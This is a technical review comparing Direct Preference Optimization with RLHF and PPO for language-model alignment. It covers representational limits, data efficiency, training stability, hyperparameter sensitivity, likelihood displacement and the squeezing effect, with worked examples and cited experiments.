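In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the untrained reference model, even though every label is as informative as the Bradley-Terry model allows. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues relies on an approximation that is accurate for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model. In this example, however, DPO lowers the average reward for any $\beta$.

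RLHF does better here only because it has the true reward. Suppose the reward model had the same limitation as the policy, so it could only give A, B and C the scores $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. It would learn $\alpha = 1$ from the same lopsided data, rank B last, and lead RLHF to exactly the DPO policy, as the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues implies. The example therefore supports RLHF only when the reward model is more flexible than the policy, or has an easier task.

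Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse all the combinations. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure success by the shared objective (the average true reward minus the KL penalty).

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO equal or better |
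| **Policy cannot** | RLHF equal or better | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can be better |

RLHF therefore does better when the policy is weak, because it first learns the correct reward and then looks for the best available policy, whereas a weak reward model gives DPO the advantage because DPO does not train one. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs for labelling during training, cannot always close the gap that a weak policy causes. But when the policy and reward model have the same limits, online DPO can do better than both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

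Their experiments with GPT-2-large agree with the table. They used an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward and weakened one component at a time. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they left the policy intact and trained only the last part of the reward model. These weaknesses were artificial, so the experiments confirm the theory but don't show which situation is typical of large models.

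Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified version of DPO, AuxDPO, whose results offer indirect evidence about larger models. AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, which can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The correction is based on the theory and led to a large improvement, but the extra numbers could have helped for some other reason, and the experiment didn't include RLHF.

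### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

The argument for RLHF depends on whether the policy is usually weaker than the reward model. Engineers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, or from a smaller one. Shi and colleagues point out that Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Judged by size alone, a smaller reward model favours DPO.

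The reward model has a simpler task than the policy. It scores a finished response, whereas the policy must choose each token before the rest of the response exists. The ideal probability of a first token therefore depends on how well the reference model would continue from it.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't. After one opening token the reference model reaches a good ending half the time, and after another only a tenth of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the first opening over the second by almost exactly 5. A reward model only has to recognise a good ending, but a DPO policy also has to learn that factor of 5, which depends on how often the reference model reaches a good ending after each opening as well as on what people want.

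Shi and colleagues show that this can make DPO need more data. They consider two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, and its error shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ preference pairs. In the DPO policy, the reference model's continuations mix the features, so all $d$ of them matter and the error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, while $d$ is 1,000.

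The faster rate requires a search for the best small set of features when fitting the reward model, which is generally impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, but its guaranteed error shrinks only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At the sample sizes where they prove the lower limit for DPO, that guarantee is weaker than the one for DPO. The theorem therefore shows that, in principle, learning a reward can take much less data than learning a policy, but it does not establish that ordinary reward-model training achieves this.

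Swamy and colleagues make a broader version of the argument, based on what they call a generation-verification gap. In many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes, while solving one requires a search. They suggest that on such problems, training on preference data quickly finds a simple reward model, even if it has the same architecture as the policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies, including many whose implicit rewards are needlessly complicated.

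This would explain how RLHF can do better than DPO without any new information. The loss of information in the reward model could even help by ruling out complicated solutions that happen to fit the preference pairs.

To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so that differences between DPO and PPO as optimisers could not affect the comparison. They also considered other explanations for the advantage of online training, such as better control of the distance from the reference model, or reward models that can learn from a wider range of data. They concluded that none of these fully explained the advantage, and that the generation-verification gap had the "least evidence against" it.

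That claim is modest, and a later experiment directly challenged it. In that experiment, a model's implicit reward learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once) that the model could not generate. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it favours combining a separate reward model with newly generated responses, but not PPO in particular, since the online training in these experiments used the DPO loss.

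### How far the reference model holds the policy back

Another criticism is that a DPO policy may remain more likely to write the responses people rejected than the ones they chose. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a trained policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Unlike preference accuracy, it uses the policy's own probabilities without dividing them by the reference model's.

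On one set of human comparisons, the DPO version of Zephyr-7B had a ranking accuracy of 42%, worse than guessing. This is partly because each additional token lowers a response's total probability, while people tend to choose longer responses. After Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the accuracy rose to 54%. Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40% without the correction and 53% with it, so this problem is not specific to DPO.

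Chen and colleagues then calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share $p$ of people prefer the chosen response, the exact optimum of either DPO or RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, 60% of people prefer the chosen one, and $\beta = 0.1$, then the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7. This only partly offsets the factor of 100, so the optimal policy still writes the rejected response $100/57.7 \approx 1.7$ times as often as the chosen one.

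RLHF's optimum has the same fault, if it is one, because the formula applies to both methods. With a 60% preference, the chosen response's reward is only about 0.41 higher, and making that response any more likely would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. When the policy writes one of these two responses, training still raises the probability that it is the chosen one from 1% to 37%. The implicit reward also ranks the pair correctly and predicts the 60% preference exactly.

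A small change to the example would reverse the ranking. With a 62% preference, or with $\beta$ reduced to 0.08, the optimal policy would generate the chosen response more often than the rejected one. Under either method, anyone who finds the original outcome unacceptable can lower $\beta$ or start from a better reference model.

Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve over a range of values of $\beta$. The median was 99% for both Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat, but actual training fell far short of that, so the optimum was not the main obstacle to accurate ranking in the models they tested.

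The DPO gradient helps explain why. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 47 lower than for the rejected one, a gap that can easily arise when one response is longer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the two equal probability only once the margin reaches 4.7. By then the pair's loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.01 and its gradient weight from 0.5 to about 0.01, so the pair contributes very little further pressure to rank the chosen response higher. In the 100-to-1 example, the weight would still be 0.39 when the two probabilities became equal. DPO can therefore correct moderate errors in the reference model much more easily than large ones.

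Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and claim that in such cases the two methods no longer have the same objective. According to their Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if, for every pair,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. This condition means that RLHF's optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. When it fails, they argue, RLHF still balances reward against the KL penalty, while DPO only increases the chosen response's advantage relative to the reference model.

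The 100-to-1 example tests the theorem directly because it violates the condition, with −4.61 on the left side and −4.05 on the right. If the labels reflect the true preferences, 60% of them favour the chosen response and 40% the other. The average DPO loss at margin $u$ is then $-0.6\log\sigma(u) - 0.4\log\sigma(-u)$, which is lowest at $u = 0.41$. RLHF's optimum has the same margin, so the two methods agree, although the theorem implies they should not.

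The error is in the proof, whose two halves make different assumptions about the labels. Yang and colleagues assume labels in their true proportions to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but assume that every label favours the chosen response to show that the methods disagree when it fails. With one-sided labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum whether or not the condition holds. A reward model trained on the same labels would have the same problem, but Yang and colleagues give RLHF the true reward instead. They acknowledge in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds, and that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response when it fails.

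A poor reference model can still limit how accurately the trained model ranks preference pairs. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$. This implies that even a perfectly trained model would rank only about 55% of pairs correctly, far below the 99% that Chen and colleagues calculated for other models and data.

The gap probably reflects how each team estimated the strength of preferences. Chen and colleagues used the share of raters who agreed, and when a few raters all agree, the formula gives an infinitely strong preference. In Yang and colleagues' data, the average difference in reward was only 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means that people prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. That is implausibly close to chance, so 45.5% is probably too high. But the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation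 of about 47, and even a typical preference of 73% would shift them by only 10, so many pairs would still violate the condition.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, either with DPO or with their own variant, which requires a larger margin on pairs where the reference model gives a response low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the test of open-ended answers, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 17.2%, compared with 27.6% for the variant. With the original reference model, the win rates were much closer, at 25.1% and 26.6%, though these came from a separate evaluation with a different judge. A poor reference model seems to harm DPO considerably, and a larger margin can undo some of the damage. Yang and colleagues did not train a model with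 PPO from the same starting point, so the experiment does not show whether RLHF would have done better.

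## Whether DPO training runs more steadily than PPO

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, still credit DPO with better training stability, but "stable" can mean three things. It can mean that runs do not diverge, so the policy neither collapses into nonsense nor finishes worse than it began. It can also mean that results vary little across random seeds and settings, or that longer training does no harm, which depends on how the DPO loss changes the probabilities of individual responses. DPO has a sound theoretical advantage in avoiding divergence, but the experiments on seeds and settings are less favorable to it.

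### Why DPO has fewer ways to go wrong

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a bad update cannot affect the data for the next one, and the gradient for any batch is exact. Each pair's weight in the gradient starts at $\beta/2$ and never exceeds $\beta$, so even a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, perhaps because someone mislabelled it, can at most double its weight.

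Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, prove a related upper limit on the gradient for each prompt. The limit is low when the model's preferences vary little across pairs of responses to that prompt. Small gradients do not destabilize training, but the model learns little from them. Guo and colleagues got a better model by training on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the most varied preferences than by training on the full dataset.

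The cap on a pair's weight stops one pair from dominating a batch, but it does not cap the size of an update. Language models are usually trained with an optimizer such as AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that this makes updates largely independent of the gradient's magnitude. The learning rate therefore still determines how far the policy moves.

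The DPO loss is also convex in the margin $u$. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is always positive, so the curve has no local minima where training could get stuck. In logistic regression, the margin is a linear function of the parameters, so the loss is convex in the parameters too. A neural network multiplies parameters together across its layers, so its loss is not guaranteed to be convex in the parameters.

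The DPO loss is convex in the margin $u$, but not necessarily in the network's parameters. For example, if a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its margin is $u = ab$, the loss is about 0.02 at both $a=b=2$ and $a=b=-2$, but 0.69 at their midpoint, $a=b=0$. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so training that started exactly there would never move. Supervised fine-tuning, like DPO, applies a convex loss to a non-convex network, and it usually works well but without any guarantee.

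PPO has more sources of trouble. Its training data come from the policy, so each update changes what the next batch contains. The reward model may misjudge the new responses, and the critic has to predict the expected reward of a policy that keeps changing. Wei and colleagues separate the resulting errors with a standard formula. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g_B$ an estimate from $B$ responses, then

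$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $b$ is the bias and $V$ the variance of the estimate from one response. Relying on a critic usually lowers $V$, but its mistakes contribute to $b$. Larger batches shrink only the variance term. DPO has some sampling noise too, but no critic to bias its gradient.

Wei and colleagues also estimate how closely the direction of an update matches the true gradient. The expected cosine of the angle between them is roughly $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, $\nu$ measures the noise and $B$ is the batch size. For GRPO on a simulated running robot with episodes of 200 steps, $\nu$ was about 4,000. At that level, even an unbiased estimate from a batch of 64 has an expected cosine of only about 0.13, so most of the update is noise. A batch of 4,096 raises the cosine to 0.71. They measured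 only control tasks, so the numbers may be very different for language models.

### How much of the trouble is specific to PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues showed that PPO's results depended strongly on its implementation. They trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts. Each row adds one change to the row above.

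| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO with batch size 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Basic PPO cut the model's success on introductory problems by more than half. The reward came from test cases, which do not have a reward model's errors, so the drop must have come mainly from the optimisation. Advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reversed nearly all of the drop. The moving reference model, a slowly updated average of the policy's weights, helps because the KL penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

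Xu and colleagues don't report repeating their runs with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a fall of 20 points probably is not. PPO's fragility also depended on the task. On a dialogue dataset, the same basic version of PPO raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 0.532 to 0.706, and all three changes together added only 0.012. DPO also collapsed on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, where it produced meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the test problems. The fine-tuned model it started from had solved 15.2% of them.

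Another reply to the stability argument is to keep reinforcement learning but drop most of PPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start out random. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so noisy gradients are less likely to destabilize its training.

The experiments varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic's predictions for unfinished responses. The reward rose steadily as that reliance fell, and was highest for the version with the most variance and the least bias. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The simplified algorithm's win rate was 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points higher than full PPO's across three combinations of model and dataset.

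Ahmadian and colleagues then removed the critic as well. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which treats the whole response as one action and follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and $b$ is now a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline for a successful response is 1/3 and for a failed one 2/3, so their advantages are +2/3 and −2/3.

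On a dialogue dataset with Llama 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to the dataset's chosen replies in 32.0% of comparisons, compared with 55.3% for REINFORCE, 61.9% for DPO and 64.1% for RLOO with four responses per prompt. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 104 for DPO, so something had probably gone wrong with the PPO run. That would fit PPO's reputation for being hard to tune, but it makes the 32.0% a poor guide to what well-tuned PPO can do. The RLOO results are more informative because they show that reinforcement learning can work well without the parts of PPO that people find hardest to tune.

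The newer experiments by Wei and colleagues, with more than 1,200 training runs, limit the claim that variance hardly matters. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. A critic therefore seems worth having when responses are scarce or tasks are long. However, the critic in these experiments was unusually good, because Wei and colleagues trained it in advance and showed it information the policy could not see, such as the reference answer.

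Training can also collapse without a critic. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With one variant of GRPO, accuracy fell from 19.6% to 0.15% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 5.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Clipping was active 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, and the KL divergence stopped being a valid number. Li gave every algorithm the same learning rate and used no KL penalty for the GRPO variants, so tuning might have prevented the failure. Under the same conditions, ordinary GRPO gave the larger model its highest accuracy of any method, 58.0%.

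### How much tuning DPO needs

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a method that needs little tuning, but its early users struggled until they tried much lower learning rates. $\beta$ may be easier to set in DPO than in reinforcement learning. Lambert explains in his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that in DPO, $\beta$ fixes the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model in advance, whereas a reinforcement learning run also depends on its recent batches. He adds that the best value varies with the model and the data.

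Researchers who want good results from DPO do tune its hyperparameters. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a better choice of reference model, describes tuning as crucial to preference optimization. Its search for ordinary DPO covered seven values of $\beta$, from 0.005 to 1, and then four learning rates for the two best.

The most thorough test comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 295 Elo points separated the best of sixteen settings from the worst. (Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap this large means the better model wins about 84.5% of comparisons.) The best setting improved on the fine-tuned starting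 model by only 176 points, while the worst left it about 120 points below where it began.

Good settings did not carry over well between model sizes or datasets. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings that every model size shared. Their rankings on chat benchmarks agreed reasonably well between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On the average of all benchmarks, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter one. Changing the data mattered just as much. When they tuned the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on one preference dataset and then switched to UltraFeedback, the best setting from the first dataset was the worst of the nine on the second.

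The best learning rate also depends on the goal of training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was $4\times10^{-7}$ for chat and five times that for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Both were far below the $3\times10^{-5}$ that Mahadik and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. The best $\beta$ on their main dataset was 0.01 at every model size, a tenth of the default in the DPO paper. This was also the lowest value they tried, so the true optimum may be lower.

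The loss on held-out pairs was little help in finding good settings. Its correlation with the average benchmark score was only 0.14, and for the smallest model the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. A DPO run can therefore have a stable loss curve and still produce a poor model. Short trial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the rankings of the settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings, depending on model size, so much of the tuning that DPO needs can be done before a full run.

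The need for tuning probably also depends on how demanding the task is. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences in results across values of the learning rate and $\beta$. Its task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Training can go wrong in far fewer ways on this task than on open-ended conversation.

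None of this shows that PPO is less sensitive. Mahadik and colleagues tuned only DPO and ran each setting once. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it covers the same three models trained with both methods. The learning rates for DPO ranged from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, a factor of 100, while those for PPO varied by a factor of only 4. These ranges don't show that DPO is more sensitive, because the batch sizes also differed and larger batches usually allow higher learning rates. The paper also doesn't report how much worse the models did with settings other than the ones it lists.

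A fair test would give both methods the same tuning budget and report the whole spread of results, including failed runs. Li cites one benchmark of suitable size, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher and colleagues (2025), which covers 3,500 runs across 17 algorithms, with varied hyperparameters but a single model size. Li's own comparison used the same learning rate for all the main methods rather than tuning it for each one.

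### Variation between random seeds

DPO's results seem to vary little when only the random seed changes. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds, for both ordinary DPO and the variant it proposes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model to describe its own internal activity, the improvement over supervised fine-tuning was much larger than the variation across five seeds. Both results suggest that DPO's gains are repeatable, but neither paper compares DPO with PPO.

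Li compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and found that their scores varied almost equally between seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation over three seeds was 0.61 points for DPO, 0.57 for GRPO and 0.59 for supervised fine-tuning. Two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model differed much more, scoring 16.5% and 12.4%. Li interprets this as instability, but scores at that size depended heavily on format. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict rules about how to write the answer and 62.9% under looser ones, so the two runs may differ mainly in how they formatted their answers.

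Variance estimates from so few runs are unreliable. Elsewhere in the same work, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on five seeds and obtained a standard deviation of 2.27 points, almost four times the earlier figure. Li also found a bug in the software that shuffled the training data. It ignored the seed, so three supposedly independent runs all scored exactly 51.18%, which made DPO look perfectly stable. Li suspects that the same bug affects other studies, so some published claims of low variance may be invalid.

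The clearest evidence in DPO's favour comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compares five sequences of training methods on three models, using three seeds and data with varying political content. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. But when GRPO followed DPO, the effect depended on the model and the measure, so a stable DPO stage does not ensure that later reinforcement learning will be stable.

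### When DPO uses the policy's own responses

Much of the theoretical case for DPO's stability depends on its use of fixed data. Many practitioners now give up part of that advantage by training on the policy's own new responses, as Meta did for Llama 3. The policy then influences its own training data, as it does in PPO, although the data usually stay fixed within each round. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) warns, citing earlier work, that relying too heavily on such responses is likely to make DPO unstable and can cause a large drop in performance.

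Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on a safety dataset, using a reward model to label new responses in each round. The share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the fourth, with no sign of collapse. On the APPS programming problems, where test cases provided almost perfect labels, the same approach reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's success on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. Basic PPO reduced it much more, but well-tuned PPO improved on the starting model.

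## What DPO's loss leaves uncontrolled

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between a pair's implicit rewards, so it can fall smoothly while the model gets worse. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. Policy A below comes from that example, and policy B has the same loss.

| Policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Chosen response, compared with the reference |
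|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −38 | −47 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 7.4 times more likely |
| B | −50 | −59 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 22,000 times less likely |

Both policies have learned the comparison equally well, and the pair has the same gradient weight under either. Lowering the probability of one long response hardly matters, because any single long response is already improbable. But similar good responses may also lose probability, and that probability may go to responses nobody has judged.

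### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss. This seems odd, because the DPO gradient includes a push towards the chosen response. But the same step also pushes the rejected response down, and both responses depend on the same parameters. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them in proportion to

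$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

A small gradient step on DPO's loss widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of those log-probabilities. This quantity is never negative, so the margin can grow even while the chosen response becomes less likely, which happens when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. With $g_w = (1,1)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, for instance, the relative changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are −1 and −2. Gradients tend to overlap like this when the two responses are similar.

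Razin and colleagues showed the effect in nearly the simplest setting possible. Their models had to answer with a single token whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token before DPO | After its largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
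|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |

The fall in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases "benign" and reserve "catastrophic" for cases where the probability goes to much worse answers, such as "Yes" when the preferred answer was "No".

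They trace the catastrophic cases to how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score before the softmax is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose the vectors had only one coordinate, the strength of negation, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. The state then moves by $1 - 2 = -1$, which changes the scores by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. No gains on Never, as the loss requires, but only Yes's score rises. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but subtracting two similar ones still removes much of what they have in common.

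The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. Where both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the data paired similar responses, like No and Never. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

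To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This is the overlap condition above with internal states in place of gradients. They split UltraFeedback into groups of 512 pairs by score and trained on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses fell further as the score increased, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues (2024) had already reported falling probabilities in *Smaug* and suggested that pairs with nearly identical text were the cause, but text similarity did not predict the fall in these experiments.

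Not every fall is a problem, though. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big],$$

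which is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy, including a good one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, take this argument from *From $r$ to $Q^*$* and test it on models that summarise Reddit posts. As the chosen responses became less likely, the win rate first rose, and it dropped only once the fall had gone past a certain point. Razin and colleagues likewise think that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, given how well DPO has worked there. A falling chosen probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's answers, but it isn't evidence of damage by itself.

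### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes. When training lowers the probability of one softmax output, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the lowered output was already improbable.

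This happens because of the softmax gradient. A step of size 1 that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score by one minus its probability, and raises the score of each other token by that other token's probability. In an example with four possible tokens, D is the rejected one.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
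| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D's probability was already close to zero, but A's still rose by 0.09, mostly taken from B. If B were a good answer, pushing down D would have made B much rarer.

This example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If B were the chosen token at the same position, DPO would raise B's score by 1, lower D's by 1 and leave the other scores unchanged, so B would become more likely. The squeezing effect alone therefore cannot cause displacement at that position. It matters after the two responses diverge, because the tokens that follow have different contexts and the two pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real models, where the strength of each push also depends on how training on one response influences others.

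Still, their account fits several observations. When they tracked responses similar to the chosen and rejected ones during DPO, none became more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, which has no downward push, the probability of the chosen response rarely drops. They also suggest that squeezing may make a model repeat phrases, and it might have contributed to the meaningless code that Xu and colleagues got from DPO on CodeContest.

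This account can't fully explain displacement. It implies that training on the policy's own responses should help, because the policy already assigns them fairly high probability, but the collapse in refusals happened with responses the models had generated themselves. Those responses were probable but very similar to one another, and similarity is a separate cause of displacement.

Reinforcement learning has a more direct safeguard, because it scores whatever the policy generates. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model trained with GRPO kept to the required output format in every test, even with no KL penalty, while DPO failed at low $\beta$. GRPO gave every malformed output a reward of −1, whereas the DPO loss covered only the two responses in each pair. But this case favours GRPO, because a program can check a format perfectly. A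 learned reward model might miss other kinds of bad output.

### Margins without a limit

The DPO loss also has no finite optimum when every label favours the same response, as Yang and colleagues prove. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

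Labels in a preference dataset are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's label is always one-sided. The true preference implies a reward margin of only $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, but DPO's loss on a one-sided label keeps falling as the margin grows.

In this situation, $\beta$ controls how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. With a higher $\beta$, a pair's gradient weight shrinks after a smaller change in the policy, but further training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses at any value of $\beta$.

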